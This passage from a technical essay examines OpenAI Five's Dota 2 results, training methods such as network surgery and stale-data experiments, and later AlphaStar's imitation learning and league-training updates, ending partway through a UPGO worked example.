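On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG in 38 minutes in the first game and 21 in the second. The first game was close for a while. About five minutes in, OG killed several heroes in quick succession, and the agent's estimate of its chance of winning dropped. At around 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row, and its estimate rose to 95%. Irpan (2019) noted that OG had won the last world championship but stood only eleventh in one current ranking. He didn't think the ranking mattered much, since the agent had beaten other professional teams too, and that seems right.

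Afterwards, OG's captain N0tail was asked whether OG could win one game out of five if they kept playing, and he said yes, for sure. With 50 games, he expected OG to start winning "very very reliably". He thought the agent had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, meaning what each team can see, but two games were too few to tell whether he was right.

### The public Arena

Five days later, from 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play against the agent. The competitive games in this Arena are the best evidence of how OpenAI Five coped with a wide range of opponents. It played 7,257 of them against 3,193 teams and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Berner and colleagues report a win rate of 99.4%.

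That figure counts all 3,140 games that people abandoned, 43% of the total, as wins for the agent. Some people left right after a bad draft, before the game had begun. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. This rate is only slightly lower, and it may slightly understate how well the agent played, because people mostly left games they were losing.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that humans first won after 459 games, a little over six hours after play began. The 115 players who beat the agent had an average MMR of 6,500. A year earlier, OpenAI had put the 99th percentile at 5,500, so most of the winners were excellent players. Teams that won at least once won 24% of their games.

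One team won ten games, which WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* describes as a winning streak. This is unlikely to be luck, since even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. OpenAI Five did not learn during the Arena, so teams could reuse a plan that had worked, and WIN.gg reports that they repeated whatever had worked best.

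Berner and colleagues do not describe the winning tactics, so it is unclear whether other teams could have copied them. The players' comments give some hints. N0tail had pointed to vision. David "MoonMeander" Tan, who played against the agent in August 2018, similarly said in PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* that nobody could beat it on mechanical skill, so people would have to use hidden areas, items and abilities in ways it did not predict.

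Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue every weakness and that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. The agent lost only 42 games, which supports his claim. An exploit that an average team could use, like the creep trick of 2017, would have spread within hours and led to far more losses. But the ten wins suggest that a very good team could find a harder exploit and keep using it.

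The Arena was also a weaker test of N0tail's prediction than its size suggests. Teams played just over two games on average, far fewer than 50. The agent was available for four days, and people had to search for its weaknesses by hand. Berner and colleagues do not report training a program specifically to beat OpenAI Five, the method researchers later used to find serious flaws in superhuman Go programs.

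### Was it superhuman?

Berner and colleagues call OpenAI Five's performance superhuman. The main objection is that it played a reduced game. A team can have 6,188 line-ups with 17 heroes, compared with about 168 million with the full list of 117, so the reduced game allowed roughly one in 27,000 of the full game's line-ups. Excluding some items narrowed the range of strategies further. The agent had only ever played this version, which the human teams knew far less well than full Dota 2.

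OpenAI argues that a larger hero pool would mainly have required more training. Berner and colleagues trained small agents with hero pools of different sizes and found that early learning was only about 20% slower with 80 heroes than with 17. They suggest that a full-scale run with the larger pool might reach a similar level with about 20% more training time, but warn that the slowdown could get worse later in training.

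To compare the agents fairly, the team tested all of them on the same five heroes, so the experiment shows only how much the additional heroes delayed learning of those five, not how well the agents played the others. After The International, OpenAI also spent several weeks training the main agent with up to 25 heroes. Its play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of players and was still improving, but OpenAI found that it was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time for the OG match. OpenAI suspected that the network was too small, the matchmaking was poor or the training was too short, but did not have time to find out which.

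OpenAI Five received data on every visible unit at every step, whereas a person sees one part of the map at a time and has to click on things to get the details. Berner and colleagues acknowledge this difference but do not believe that it significantly biases the comparison with people. They add that the agent also lacked a few small pieces of information that people have. For example, an early version could not see the area affected by a spell called Shrapnel, and OpenAI watched it walk in and then leave once its health started to fall.

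The agent's reaction time became closer to a human's as the project went on. The 2017 bot reacted in 67 milliseconds and the OpenAI Five of June 2018 in 80. The final version averaged 217, while people take about 250 in simple laboratory tests and probably longer in the middle of a Dota 2 match. It was therefore somewhat faster than a person, and it never got tired or had its attention on the wrong part of the map. Irpan thought that its play against OG looked like that of a person with very good mechanics, whereas earlier versions had looked superhuman.

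In June 2018, OpenAI argued that the playing field was fairly even because people learned from the one-against-one bot and adapted to it. Dozens of professionals practised with it, and the commentator Blitz said that it changed how people played one-against-one. But people can also learn from an opponent that has an unfair advantage, so this is weak evidence. The losses of August 2018 support OpenAI's argument better, because the agent already had complete access to visible information and paiN Gaming still beat it. Instant information was therefore not enough to beat professionals, though it may well have helped in the large team fights that OpenAI Five relied on. Measuring how much it helped would require testing a version with a restricted view, and Berner and colleagues report no such test. DeepMind did make AlphaStar view its game through a camera.

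OpenAI Five can fairly be called superhuman at its reduced version of the game, against teams that had little chance to study it. The term is too strong for Dota 2 as people normally play it, or for play against opponents with time to practise against the same fixed version of the agent.

### Skill bought with experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, raised a more basic objection, which would apply even if OpenAI Five had played all 117 heroes. He argues that skill at a task is little evidence of intelligence unless one also knows what went into acquiring it. With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, developers can reach almost any level of skill with a system that may still handle anything new poorly. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given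 its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has already met. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

By this measure, OpenAI Five does badly. Someone who plays Dota 2 for eight hours a day for ten years accumulates a little over three years of game time. OpenAI Five had about 45,000 years, more than 13,000 times as much. N0tail's 50 games would take OG less than 40 hours, and OpenAI Five played that much in about a second and a half of training. Irpan drew much the same lesson from N0tail's remark, saying that people take pride in being able to try new things based on very few examples.

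Comparing OpenAI Five with professional players is not entirely fair to the agent, because professionals have a lifetime of other experience, including other games, while OpenAI Five started from random parameters. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for this difference by including prior knowledge. But OpenAI Five also had some prior knowledge, built in through its shaped reward and scripts.

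Berner and colleagues published their paper a month after Chollet's and do not respond to him. They concede much of his point, however, writing that their results underline how inefficiently the agent learns from each game. OpenAI had admitted in April that so much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulator, but added that this might be less serious than it sounds. The same training system had taught a robotic hand to turn a block in simulation, and the hand could then do it in reality.

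The robot hand result shows that the training method works on more than one problem when there is a good simulator. It does not answer Chollet's objection, because the hand's policy still had to learn from scratch and nothing OpenAI Five had learned about Dota 2 helped it. The objection makes the win over OG poor evidence that the agent could quickly pick up an unfamiliar game, or even an unfamiliar hero, though the win is no less impressive as play or engineering.

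### People as teammates

On the day of the OG match, OpenAI also showed people playing on the same team as the agent. The commentators Sheever and Blitz played against Capitalist and ODPixel, and copies of OpenAI Five controlled the other three heroes on each side. In training, every teammate had been a copy of the same policy. OpenAI had considered a match like this for The International but assumed it would need special training, and was very surprised by how well it worked without any. Sheever said that one of her computer-controlled teammates gave his life for her and seemed to trust that she knew what she was doing, although she said she didn't.

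The Arena offered the same mode to the public, and 18,689 people tried it, according to WIN.gg. OpenAI reported that its testers felt supported and learned from their teammates. These reports are weak evidence of good cooperation. Berner and colleagues give no results for the mixed teams, and both sides in the exhibition had the same mix, so a mixed team was certain to win. Three strong heroes can also carry a weak teammate without coordinating with that person.

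Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues ran a more careful test in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and easily get in each other's way. The cooks put onions into a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both receive the same reward.

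The team trained some agents by self-play. They also recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and trained another agent with this model as its partner. The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with a partner that behaved like a person. The agent trained with the human model did better with such partners and also did better overall in games with real people.

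The kitchen task poses the same problem as *Battle of the Sexes*. Carroll and colleagues explain that an agent can fail badly with a person if it acts as if its partner will play perfectly. It may wait for an onion the person never brings, or walk one way round a ring-shaped kitchen and meet the person coming the other way.

Later work found that more varied training helps, even without recordings of people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues trained several self-play agents from different random starting points and kept early, half-trained and finished versions of each. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. In Overcooked, people scored higher with this agent than with one trained by ordinary self-play, and preferred playing with it. The unskilled partners helped because the agent learned to cope with someone who is slow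 or makes mistakes.

Kunal Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen layouts instead, in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their agent trained only with itself, but in a huge number of automatically generated layouts, where memorising one routine was no use. It worked better with real people than the competing methods they tested. Self-play can therefore produce a decent partner if the training tasks vary enough. Random line-ups and starting conditions gave OpenAI Five some of this variety, which may be why it could work with human teammates at all, but OpenAI never tested that explanation.

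## What the Dota 2 run showed about training at scale

During the ten months OpenAI Five trained, its designers added heroes and items, gave the agent new observations and actions, and enlarged the network. Valve also kept releasing new versions of Dota 2, and the agent had to play the current one to face human teams. After most of these changes, the old parameters no longer fitted the network. OpenAI transferred them to the altered network and carried on training, a process it called surgery. Berner and colleagues report more than twenty successful surgeries, about one every two weeks. In the last, eight days before the OG match, OpenAI moved the agent to a new version of the game.

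### How surgery works

The new network should behave exactly like the old one at the moment of the switch. The simplest case is adding units to a layer. Each unit passes a weighted sum of its inputs to the next layer, which multiplies it by another weight. OpenAI gave new units random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first they had no effect on the next layer.

Suppose a layer has two units whose outputs are 3 and 1, and the next layer weights them by 0.5 and −1. The result is 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5. A third unit with random incoming weights might output 1.7. Its outgoing weight is zero, so it adds 0 × 1.7 = 0, and the result is still 0.5.

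The new unit can start learning straight away. The size of the update to an outgoing weight depends on the unit's output, here 1.7, so the first update can move the weight away from zero. After that, the incoming weights begin to learn too. If the incoming weights had also started at zero, the unit would have output zero and neither set of weights would have changed. Setting the incoming weights randomly also makes the new units differ from one another, since identical units would all learn the same thing.

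OpenAI added new observations in much the same way. When it gave the agent three timers for upcoming events on the map, it set the weights on these inputs to zero, so the timers had no effect at first. The agent then learned to use them if they helped.

Doubling the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units in August 2018 was harder, because an LSTM's units feed back into each other at every step. Large random weights for the new units would have disturbed the existing memory, and zero weights would have left the new units identical to one another. OpenAI therefore used small random weights, at the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating. The change increased the network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million.

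OpenAI also had to convert every past version in the opponent pool, since they all ran on the newest code. Conversion errors mattered more in these versions than in the current agent, which could recover a little lost skill by training. The past versions were frozen, so an error would make them permanently worse opponents to practise against.

Setting new weights to zero cannot preserve an agent's skill when the game itself changes. For example, a script originally decided when to use buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. When OpenAI gave the network this decision in every training game at once, it made worse choices than the script. The agent began adapting its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its overall skill fell. OpenAI therefore introduced such changes gradually, increasing the share of training games that included them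 from none to all. If the agent's rating dropped along the way, the team went back and increased the share more slowly.

After each surgery, OpenAI also kept the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, at zero for several hours. The optimiser scales updates using running averages of recent gradients, and these took time to build up for the new parameters.

Deciding which parameters to copy took a lot of manual work. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated it by tracing which parameters each input feature interacts with, then comparing the results for the old and new networks. They tried this on the network that played OG, adding 12 features per hero. The program transferred 98.68% of the parameters, and the faster of their two methods took 38 seconds. This shows that the program can work out which parameters to copy, but it is little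 evidence of how well the agent learns afterwards. They list continuing to train the network without "scrambling transferred weights" as an open problem.

### Rerun

After the Arena, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from random parameters, using the final network and game from the start. Berner and colleagues give two end dates for this run, but only 12 July 2019 fits their statement that it began on 18 May and took two months. Rerun used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of optimiser compute, compared with 770 ± 50 for OpenAI Five up to the OG match. It won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

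Rerun's results are good evidence that OpenAI Five's strength was not due to luck in one long run. They are also a small test of generalisation, because Rerun had trained against its own versions and OpenAI Five was a new opponent. On day 42 Rerun had a TrueSkill of 258, compared with 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG, so its advantage was not limited to one matchup. However, most of the agents used for these ratings were past versions of OpenAI Five, and Berner and colleagues report no matches between Rerun and human teams.

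Rerun would probably have improved further. OpenAI stopped it after confirming that the final code and settings worked, before the learning rate, team spirit and horizon reached OpenAI Five's final values.

OpenAI Five, by contrast, had levelled off at a lower skill level. Surgery may have caused this, but the two runs also differed in other ways. OpenAI Five had learned under older rules, and the team had experimented with its settings many times. In the last days before The International, the team repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand, hoping for a sudden improvement. With only one run of each kind, nobody can say how much of the gap came from surgery.

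Berner and colleagues estimated that retraining from scratch after each of the twenty major surgeries, at the two months Rerun took, would have required 40 months instead of ten. They call this a naive comparison, since without surgery the team would have made fewer changes. The team would also hardly have needed a champion-level agent after every change. But some features matter only to a skilled player, and because of surgery OpenAI always had a skilled agent to test them on.

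Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days to train the agent a second time, after ten months of finding out which network, rewards and settings work. That figure does not include the compute used during those ten months, so it is not an estimate of the compute needed to develop such an agent.

### The order of learning

Rerun trained on the finished game from the start, which caused a problem that OpenAI Five never had. Its agents' rewards and ratings fell as they began to use Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops to the ground when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. When OpenAI repeated the experiment without Rapiers in the shop, the rating kept rising.

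OpenAI Five had received the Rapier only in November 2018, after team spirit had reached 1, so its heroes already shared all their rewards. Rerun had access to the item while heroes still kept part of their own rewards. Berner and colleagues suspect that a valuable item passing between heroes made rewards so variable that the agent could not learn a reliable value function. They did not test this explanation, for example by introducing the Rapier late in a new run. Still, the ban shows that the item itself caused the problem. OpenAI Five may have benefited by accident from the order in which it encountered new parts of the game.

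Surgery also left remnants in the network. The 128 parameters that worked better when set to zero came from a short experiment in which OpenAI varied team spirit from game to game. The agent could observe which of four settings was in use, and the network represented each one by 128 learned numbers. OpenAI soon dropped the experiment, but its tools could not easily remove parts of a network, so it fixed the input to one setting and left the numbers in place.

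From then on, these inputs were the same in every situation. Multiplying them by the layer's weights only added a constant to each unit, which the unit's own adjustable constant could already do. OpenAI therefore expected them to be harmless, but setting them to zero improved the agent's play, while moving them in other random directions always made it worse.

### Larger batches and more heroes

OpenAI could not repeat a run like OpenAI Five for every design question, so it ran smaller experiments of about a week each. These used 64 optimiser GPUs and batches of 122,880 time steps, an eighth the size of Rerun's. The team counted how many versions of an agent, published every 32 updates, it took to reach a given TrueSkill rating, usually one between 100 and 175. An experiment that needed half as many versions as the baseline had a speedup of 2.

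Most settings had only one run. Four runs of the baseline differed by about two TrueSkill points, so the large effects below are probably real. But a single run can still go badly wrong. In the experiment where training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower, an agent trained with just five heroes did very poorly for its first 4,000 versions. That should have been the easiest case, since the tests used those same five heroes. Berner and colleagues attributed the poor performance to some instability, which they did not investigate.

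Larger batches make each update less noisy because they average the gradient over more play. With a batch eight times the baseline, the same size as Rerun's, training reached TrueSkill 175 about 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI doubled the number of machines whenever it doubled the batch, so the larger run used roughly 8/2.5 = 3.2 times as much compute to reach that level. If the same speedup applied to Rerun, it would have taken five months with the baseline batch instead of two.

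The speedup from larger batches was greater at higher ratings, and Berner and colleagues speculate that the full benefit might appear later in training. They used the same learning rate for every batch size, which may have reduced the speedup from the larger ones.

Later work on language models fits this guess. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems and compared them at equal compute. Small batches did better at first, but larger ones overtook them and reached a higher performance ceiling. Solving mathematics problems is very different from playing Dota 2, so the result makes OpenAI's guess more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

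### Looking further ahead

A separate experiment started with an agent that was already skilled. OpenAI wanted to know whether it could learn from consequences many minutes away, which depends on the horizon, H = T/(1 − γ). A reward t seconds ahead counts for about e^(−t/H) of an immediate one, so the horizon makes a large difference to distant rewards:

| Horizon | Discount factor γ | Weight of a reward six minutes ahead |
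|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.99778 | 0.2% |
| 3 minutes | 0.99926 | 14% |
| 6 minutes | 0.99963 | 37% |
| 12 minutes | 0.99981 | 61% |

OpenAI took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon, continued training copies of it with different horizons, and had them play the original. Agents with longer horizons won more often, though the gains became smaller. This held up to the longest horizons tried, which were between 6 and 12 minutes. One copy kept the three-minute horizon as a control, so extra training alone does not explain the difference.

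OpenAI Five trained on 34-second segments of play, so it learned about later events only through the value function's predictions. Its horizon grew from one minute to 14 during training. But Rerun overtook it with a six-minute horizon, so the last increase can't have been essential.

### Stale and reused data

OpenAI's system collected games while it updated the network, so some data always came from slightly outdated parameters. Berner and colleagues measure this staleness in versions, so data from version 100 has a staleness of 8 if the optimisers are working on version 108.

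PPO's probability ratio only partly corrects for the delay. Suppose the old policy chose an action 10% of the time, and the current policy chooses it 15% of the time by the time the data is used. Clipping starts at 12%, so if the action turned out well, the agent learns nothing about that choice from the sample. The data also comes from situations that the old policy reached but the current one might avoid.

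In the early design, rollout workers sent data only after a game had finished, so the data could be thousands of updates old, and the resulting gradients were often useless or harmful. To measure the effect, OpenAI made the workers hold data in a queue before sending it. An extra delay of about eight model versions (256 updates), only a few minutes in a run lasting months, slowed learning markedly. The final system therefore aimed to train on data between 0 and 1 versions old.

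Removing staleness completely was not worthwhile either. OpenAI trained an agent only on fresh data, using each sample at most once. It learned about as much per iteration as the ordinary system but took nearly three times as long to reach a TrueSkill of 150, presumably because machines spent much of their time waiting for one another.

The optimisers can also use the same data more than once. OpenAI tested this by reducing the number of machines that produced games while keeping the number of optimisers fixed. Using each sample two or three times on average roughly halved the speed of learning. With an eighth of the usual number of game-producing machines, the optimisers used each sample a measured 6.3 times on average, and the agent stalled below a TrueSkill of 75, well below the hand-written bot's rating.

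Using fewer machines to run the games is therefore a false economy. Based on OpenAI Five's cost breakdown, halving the number of rollout workers and forward-pass GPUs would cut the daily cost by about 30%. If training then took twice as long, the whole run would cost about 40% more.

The experiment does not show how much of the damage came from reusing samples, because fewer machines also meant fewer games in progress at once, so the agent saw less varied play. A cleaner test would have kept the number of games fixed and changed only how often the optimisers used each sample.

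Doubling the number of game machines cut reuse, the average number of times the optimisers use each sample, to 0.57. This helped slightly, even though much of the data was never used. The optimisers draw samples at random, so they use some more often than others even when average reuse is 1. At that average, if the buffer always discards its oldest sample, over a third of samples are never used and about a quarter are used more than once. More incoming data makes repeats rarer. OpenAI still aimed for a reuse of about 1, because the gain was small and the extra machines were expensive.

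In week-long experiments on weak agents, Berner and colleagues found that adding optimisers without enough fresh games can make training worse. They conclude that the quality of data matters even more than the amount of compute, but these experiments are too limited to support such a broad claim.

### Stale data in language models

The same problem has since arisen in reinforcement learning of language models. Some answers are much longer than others, so waiting for the slowest one leaves machines idle, but updating the model in the meantime makes the data stale.

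Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and varied the maximum staleness, counted in training steps. They compared ordinary PPO with a "decoupled" version. Decoupled PPO still accounts for which policy produced the data, but clips changes relative to a recent policy. In the earlier example, it would let a good action's probability rise from 15% to 18%, where ordinary PPO stops at 12%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition:

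| Maximum staleness | Ordinary PPO | Decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | not applicable |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

The ordinary PPO results agree with OpenAI's finding that stale data hurts, as Fu and colleagues point out. There was only one run per setting, so the especially bad result at a staleness of 4 may be a fluke. The decoupled version lost very little accuracy up to a staleness of 8, and the whole system needed less than half the training time of one that waited for fresh data. In 2019, Berner and colleagues had suggested looking for methods that cope better with old data. This is one, though its accuracy still fell by about five points when staleness was unrestricted.

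The amount of staleness that is safe varies between systems. Khatri and colleagues found a maximum lag of eight steps best in their system, which sends new parameters to the machines that write answers after every update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain part of the variation in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. GRPO is a relative of PPO that judges each answer against others to the same question. Song and Xu's team varied the learning rate and the number of updates between deliveries of new parameters to those machines. The effect of staleness depended on the product of the two, because many small updates can change a model as much as a few large ones.

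Their two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, remained stable in the main tests when this product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore required roughly halving the learning rate to keep training stable. Some runs improved for a while before they collapsed, so early progress does not prove that a setting is safe. Most settings had only one run, although three runs of the larger model at the longest interval gave the same collapse times.

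The rule may carry over to other systems, but the numerical limit clearly doesn't. OpenAI's small Dota 2 runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying that by a delay of 256 updates gives about 0.013, roughly 5,000 times the highest value at which the Llama models remained stable. OpenAI still reported only slower learning, not collapse. A team that wants to use older data has to measure the limit for its own model and task.

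Better corrections can also move that limit. *GAC* (2026) reports 53.7% average accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter model at a staleness of 16, compared with 53.8% for one trained on fresh data. Earlier corrections scored four to five points lower. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the collapse of training on old data to a narrow group of updates, which discourage words that the current model is already much less likely to choose than the old model was. If the same is true in games, much of the old data that OpenAI worked hard to avoid may have been usable, but none of these studies trained an agent to play Dota 2.

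## How AlphaStar's league worked

OpenAI steered its Dota 2 agent towards good play with a shaped reward, scripts and randomised games. For StarCraft II, DeepMind relied mainly on recordings of human games. AlphaStar's networks first learned to imitate human players, and copies of them then improved through reinforcement learning in a league of 12 agents trained alongside one another. The league provided varied opponents, and nine of its agents were trained to find weaknesses in other agents.

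### Why chance exploration fails

In *AlphaStar*, his master's thesis on the system he helped to build, Choi (2020) gives a more detailed example of why random exploration hardly ever finds a good use for aircraft. The Banshee, a Terran aircraft that can turn invisible, works well against an opponent with weak air defences. To use it, a player has to scout the opponent, put up a series of buildings, produce the aircraft, research its cloak, and then move it in, hide it and pull it back at the right moments. Leaving out any of these steps is worse than never trying the plan.

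Suppose the plan took only ten decisions and an exploring agent got each one right one time in ten. It would complete the plan in one game out of ten billion. In many of the others, it would waste resources on a half-finished plan and so learn to avoid Banshees.

According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the finished agent, even a strong league would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies without some prior knowledge. AlphaStar got that knowledge from human games.

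### The network

At each step, AlphaStar receives a list of up to 512 units, buildings and other objects, with details such as health and position. It also receives a map, divided into a grid of 128 by 128 squares, that records features such as height and which areas are currently visible. The remaining inputs are single numbers, including the time and the agent's resources.

A transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, processes the list of units and can relate every unit to every other. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, processes the map. DeepMind joined the two with what it called scatter connections, which write the transformer's description of each unit onto the map at the unit's position. An LSTM then combines everything, as in OpenAI Five.

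The network chooses the parts of an action one after another, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. In simplified form, the probability of an action is

P(action) = P(type) × P(delay | type) × P(units | type, delay) × P(target | type, delay, units),

where the bar means "given". The network therefore never has to compare 10^26 complete actions. It chooses among several hundred types, then among the units on its list, and then, if the action needs a location, among 65,536 points on a grid of 256 by 256. A component called a pointer network selects the units by picking entries from the input list, which works however long the list is.

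The delay is the time until the agent next observes the game. It averaged about 370 milliseconds but could last several seconds, and the agent could not react to anything that happened during that time.

Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's network has 139 million parameters but uses only 55 million of them to play. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study of a smaller StarCraft II agent, points out that the other 84 million belong to the value function. AlphaStar uses the value function only in training.

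### Learning to imitate people

DeepMind started with 971,000 anonymised replays that Blizzard had made public. A replay records every action in a match. The players were all rated above 3,500 MMR, which put them in the top 22%. DeepMind trained one network for each race. At every step of a replay, the network received what the player could observe and predicted what the player would do next.

Training adjusted the network's parameters to make the recorded actions more likely. The error for each recorded action is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to that action, so the error falls from 2.3 at a probability of 10% to 0.7 at 50%. When good players choose different actions, the network has to spread its probability over them, so it learns a range of strategies instead of one.

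A network trained this way could still blur different plans together. Two players who intend to build different armies may begin in the same way, and the position on the screen does not reveal which plan a player has in mind. DeepMind therefore also gave the network a summary of the player's strategy, called z. It has two parts:

- **The build order.** This is the sequence of the first 20 units and buildings that the player made.
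- **The cumulative statistics.** These record which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared at any time during the game.

With z as an input, the network learned what a player with a particular plan does in a given position. DeepMind could then choose a strategy by supplying the z from a human game. During imitation, DeepMind set z to zero in 10% of cases, so the network also learned to play without being given a strategy. AlphaStar played all its rated games against people with z set to zero.

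DeepMind then continued training on a smaller set of 16,000 games, using only winners' replays from players above 6,200 MMR. This raised the Protoss network's win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96% in Protoss-versus-Protoss games.

On Blizzard's online ladder, the imitation agents reached 3,947 MMR as Terran, 3,607 as Protoss and 3,544 as Zerg. On average, they ranked above 84% of players, even though they had never practised against an opponent. But their ratings were only slightly above the minimum for the first set of replays and far below the minimum for the second. By Blizzard's rating formula, even the Terran agent would beat a player rated 6,200 in fewer than one game in 10,000. Copying individual decisions evidently does not reproduce the skill of the people who made them. One likely reason is that small errors lead to positions that good players rarely reach,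 where the network has few examples to copy.

### Rewards for following a human plan

The second stage started from these imitation agents and rewarded them for winning. With that reward alone, an agent would probably have dropped most of what it had learned. DeepMind explains that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so an agent trained only to win concentrates on the easier ones. It plays the others less, gets worse at them, and then plays them even less.

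DeepMind used the human games in two further ways to prevent this. In part of their training, the main agents received a z drawn at random from a human game and extra rewards for following it. For the build order, the reward depended on the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. If the human order was worker, worker, supply depot, barracks, and the agent skipped one worker, the distance was 1. For the cumulative statistics, DeepMind counted the entries that differed. If the human game included both tanks and Banshees and the agent made only tanks, one entry differed.

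With these rewards, an agent that receives a z containing Banshees gains from building them, even in a game it loses. It can then practise flying them until it starts to win games with them, without having to discover the whole plan by luck. Each type of extra reward was active only a quarter of the time and had its own value function, so the agent could still learn to choose its own strategy.

The other safeguard was a penalty for drifting away from human play. It applied to every learning agent throughout the league and grew as the agent's action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation agent. The difference was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. An agent could still change its behaviour if this won enough extra games to outweigh the penalty. The drawback is that the penalty discourages moves that people rarely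 make, whether they are good or bad.

DeepMind therefore did not need rewards for collecting resources or destroying buildings, and AlphaStar had no scripts like the ones that bought items for OpenAI Five. But it still depended on human knowledge. OpenAI's approach needed a few experts who could say what mattered in Dota 2, while DeepMind's needed nearly a million recorded games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to put into z also required knowledge of StarCraft, and that imitation is possible only where people have left many recordings.

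### The learning update

AlphaStar used an actor-critic method, like OpenAI Five, but the details differed because DeepMind expected its training data to be stale. One set of machines played the games and fetched new parameters every ten seconds. Another set updated the parameters, using each piece of data twice.

**V-trace** corrects for the difference between the policy that played the game and the current one. It comes from IMPALA, an earlier DeepMind system for training on many machines. It weights what the agent learns from an action by

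ρ = min(1, π_new(a) / π_old(a)),

where the two policies' probabilities for action a stand above and below the line. If the old policy chose an action 10% of the time and the current one would choose it only 5% of the time, the sample counts for half. If the current policy would choose it 15% of the time, the ratio is 1.5, but the sample counts only once. PPO's clipping, by contrast, would by then have stopped the agent learning from a good action.

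V-trace credits an action with later events by multiplying the ratios for the steps in between. In StarCraft II, this product can shrink quickly because each action has many parts. If an action has six parts and the current policy gives each of them 0.97 times its old probability, the ratio for the whole action is 0.97^6, or about 0.83. Over 20 such steps, the product falls below 0.03, so later events hardly count even though the policy has barely changed. Many of the differences may not matter, since sending a unit to one point or to the point next to it usually has the same effect.

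To address this, DeepMind treated the parts of an action as if they were independent and updated them separately. In the example, the product for any one part after 20 steps is then 0.97^20, or about 0.54, so the update keeps much more of the information from later steps. The parts are not really independent, because the best target depends on which units are attacking, but DeepMind accepted this inaccuracy in order to keep that information.

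**TD(λ)** trains the value function. TD stands for temporal difference, because the method learns from the difference between successive predictions. The prediction at step t moves towards the target

G_t = r_t + (1 − λ)V(s_{t+1}) + λG_{t+1},

where r_t is the reward, V(s_{t+1}) is the prediction one step later and G_{t+1} is the next step's target. The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, each prediction moves only towards the next one, which is steady but passes on that prediction's errors. At 1, it moves towards the final result, which is accurate on average but very noisy. For example, if λ is 0.8, there is no immediate reward, the next prediction is 0.2 and the next target is 1, the new target is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.84.

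DeepMind deliberately did not correct the value estimates for staleness, because the correction would have made them noisier. The value function therefore partly reflects how well a slightly older policy would do.

**UPGO**, short for upgoing policy update, was new. DeepMind used it alongside V-trace to help the agent learn from good stretches of play inside games that later went wrong. It changes the parameters in the direction

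ρ_t (G_t^U − V(s_t, z)) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t, z).

The last factor is the change that makes action a_t more likely. The bracket determines whether the update goes that way or the opposite way, and how far. It compares the value function's prediction with an "upgoing return", which follows this rule:

- G_t^U = r_t + G_{t+1}^U if the agent's next action turns out at least as well as predicted.
- G_t^U = r_t + V(s_{t+1}, z) otherwise.

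DeepMind judged the next action by adding the reward it brought to the value function's prediction for the position after it. The return uses the actual rewards from the game until just before the first action that turns out worse than predicted, then uses the value function's prediction instead.

Suppose that an agent takes four actions in a row and then loses, with no rewards until the end. Before the four actions, the value function predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3, and after the last one it predicts −0.5. The third action is the mistake, since the prediction drops from 0.4 to −0.3. The table compares the signal for the first three actions under UPGO with the simplest alternative, which subtracts the prediction from the final result of −1:

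| Action | Prediction before it | Signal from the final result | Upgoing return | Signal from UPGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | −1.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Second | 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Third (the mistake) | 0.4 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

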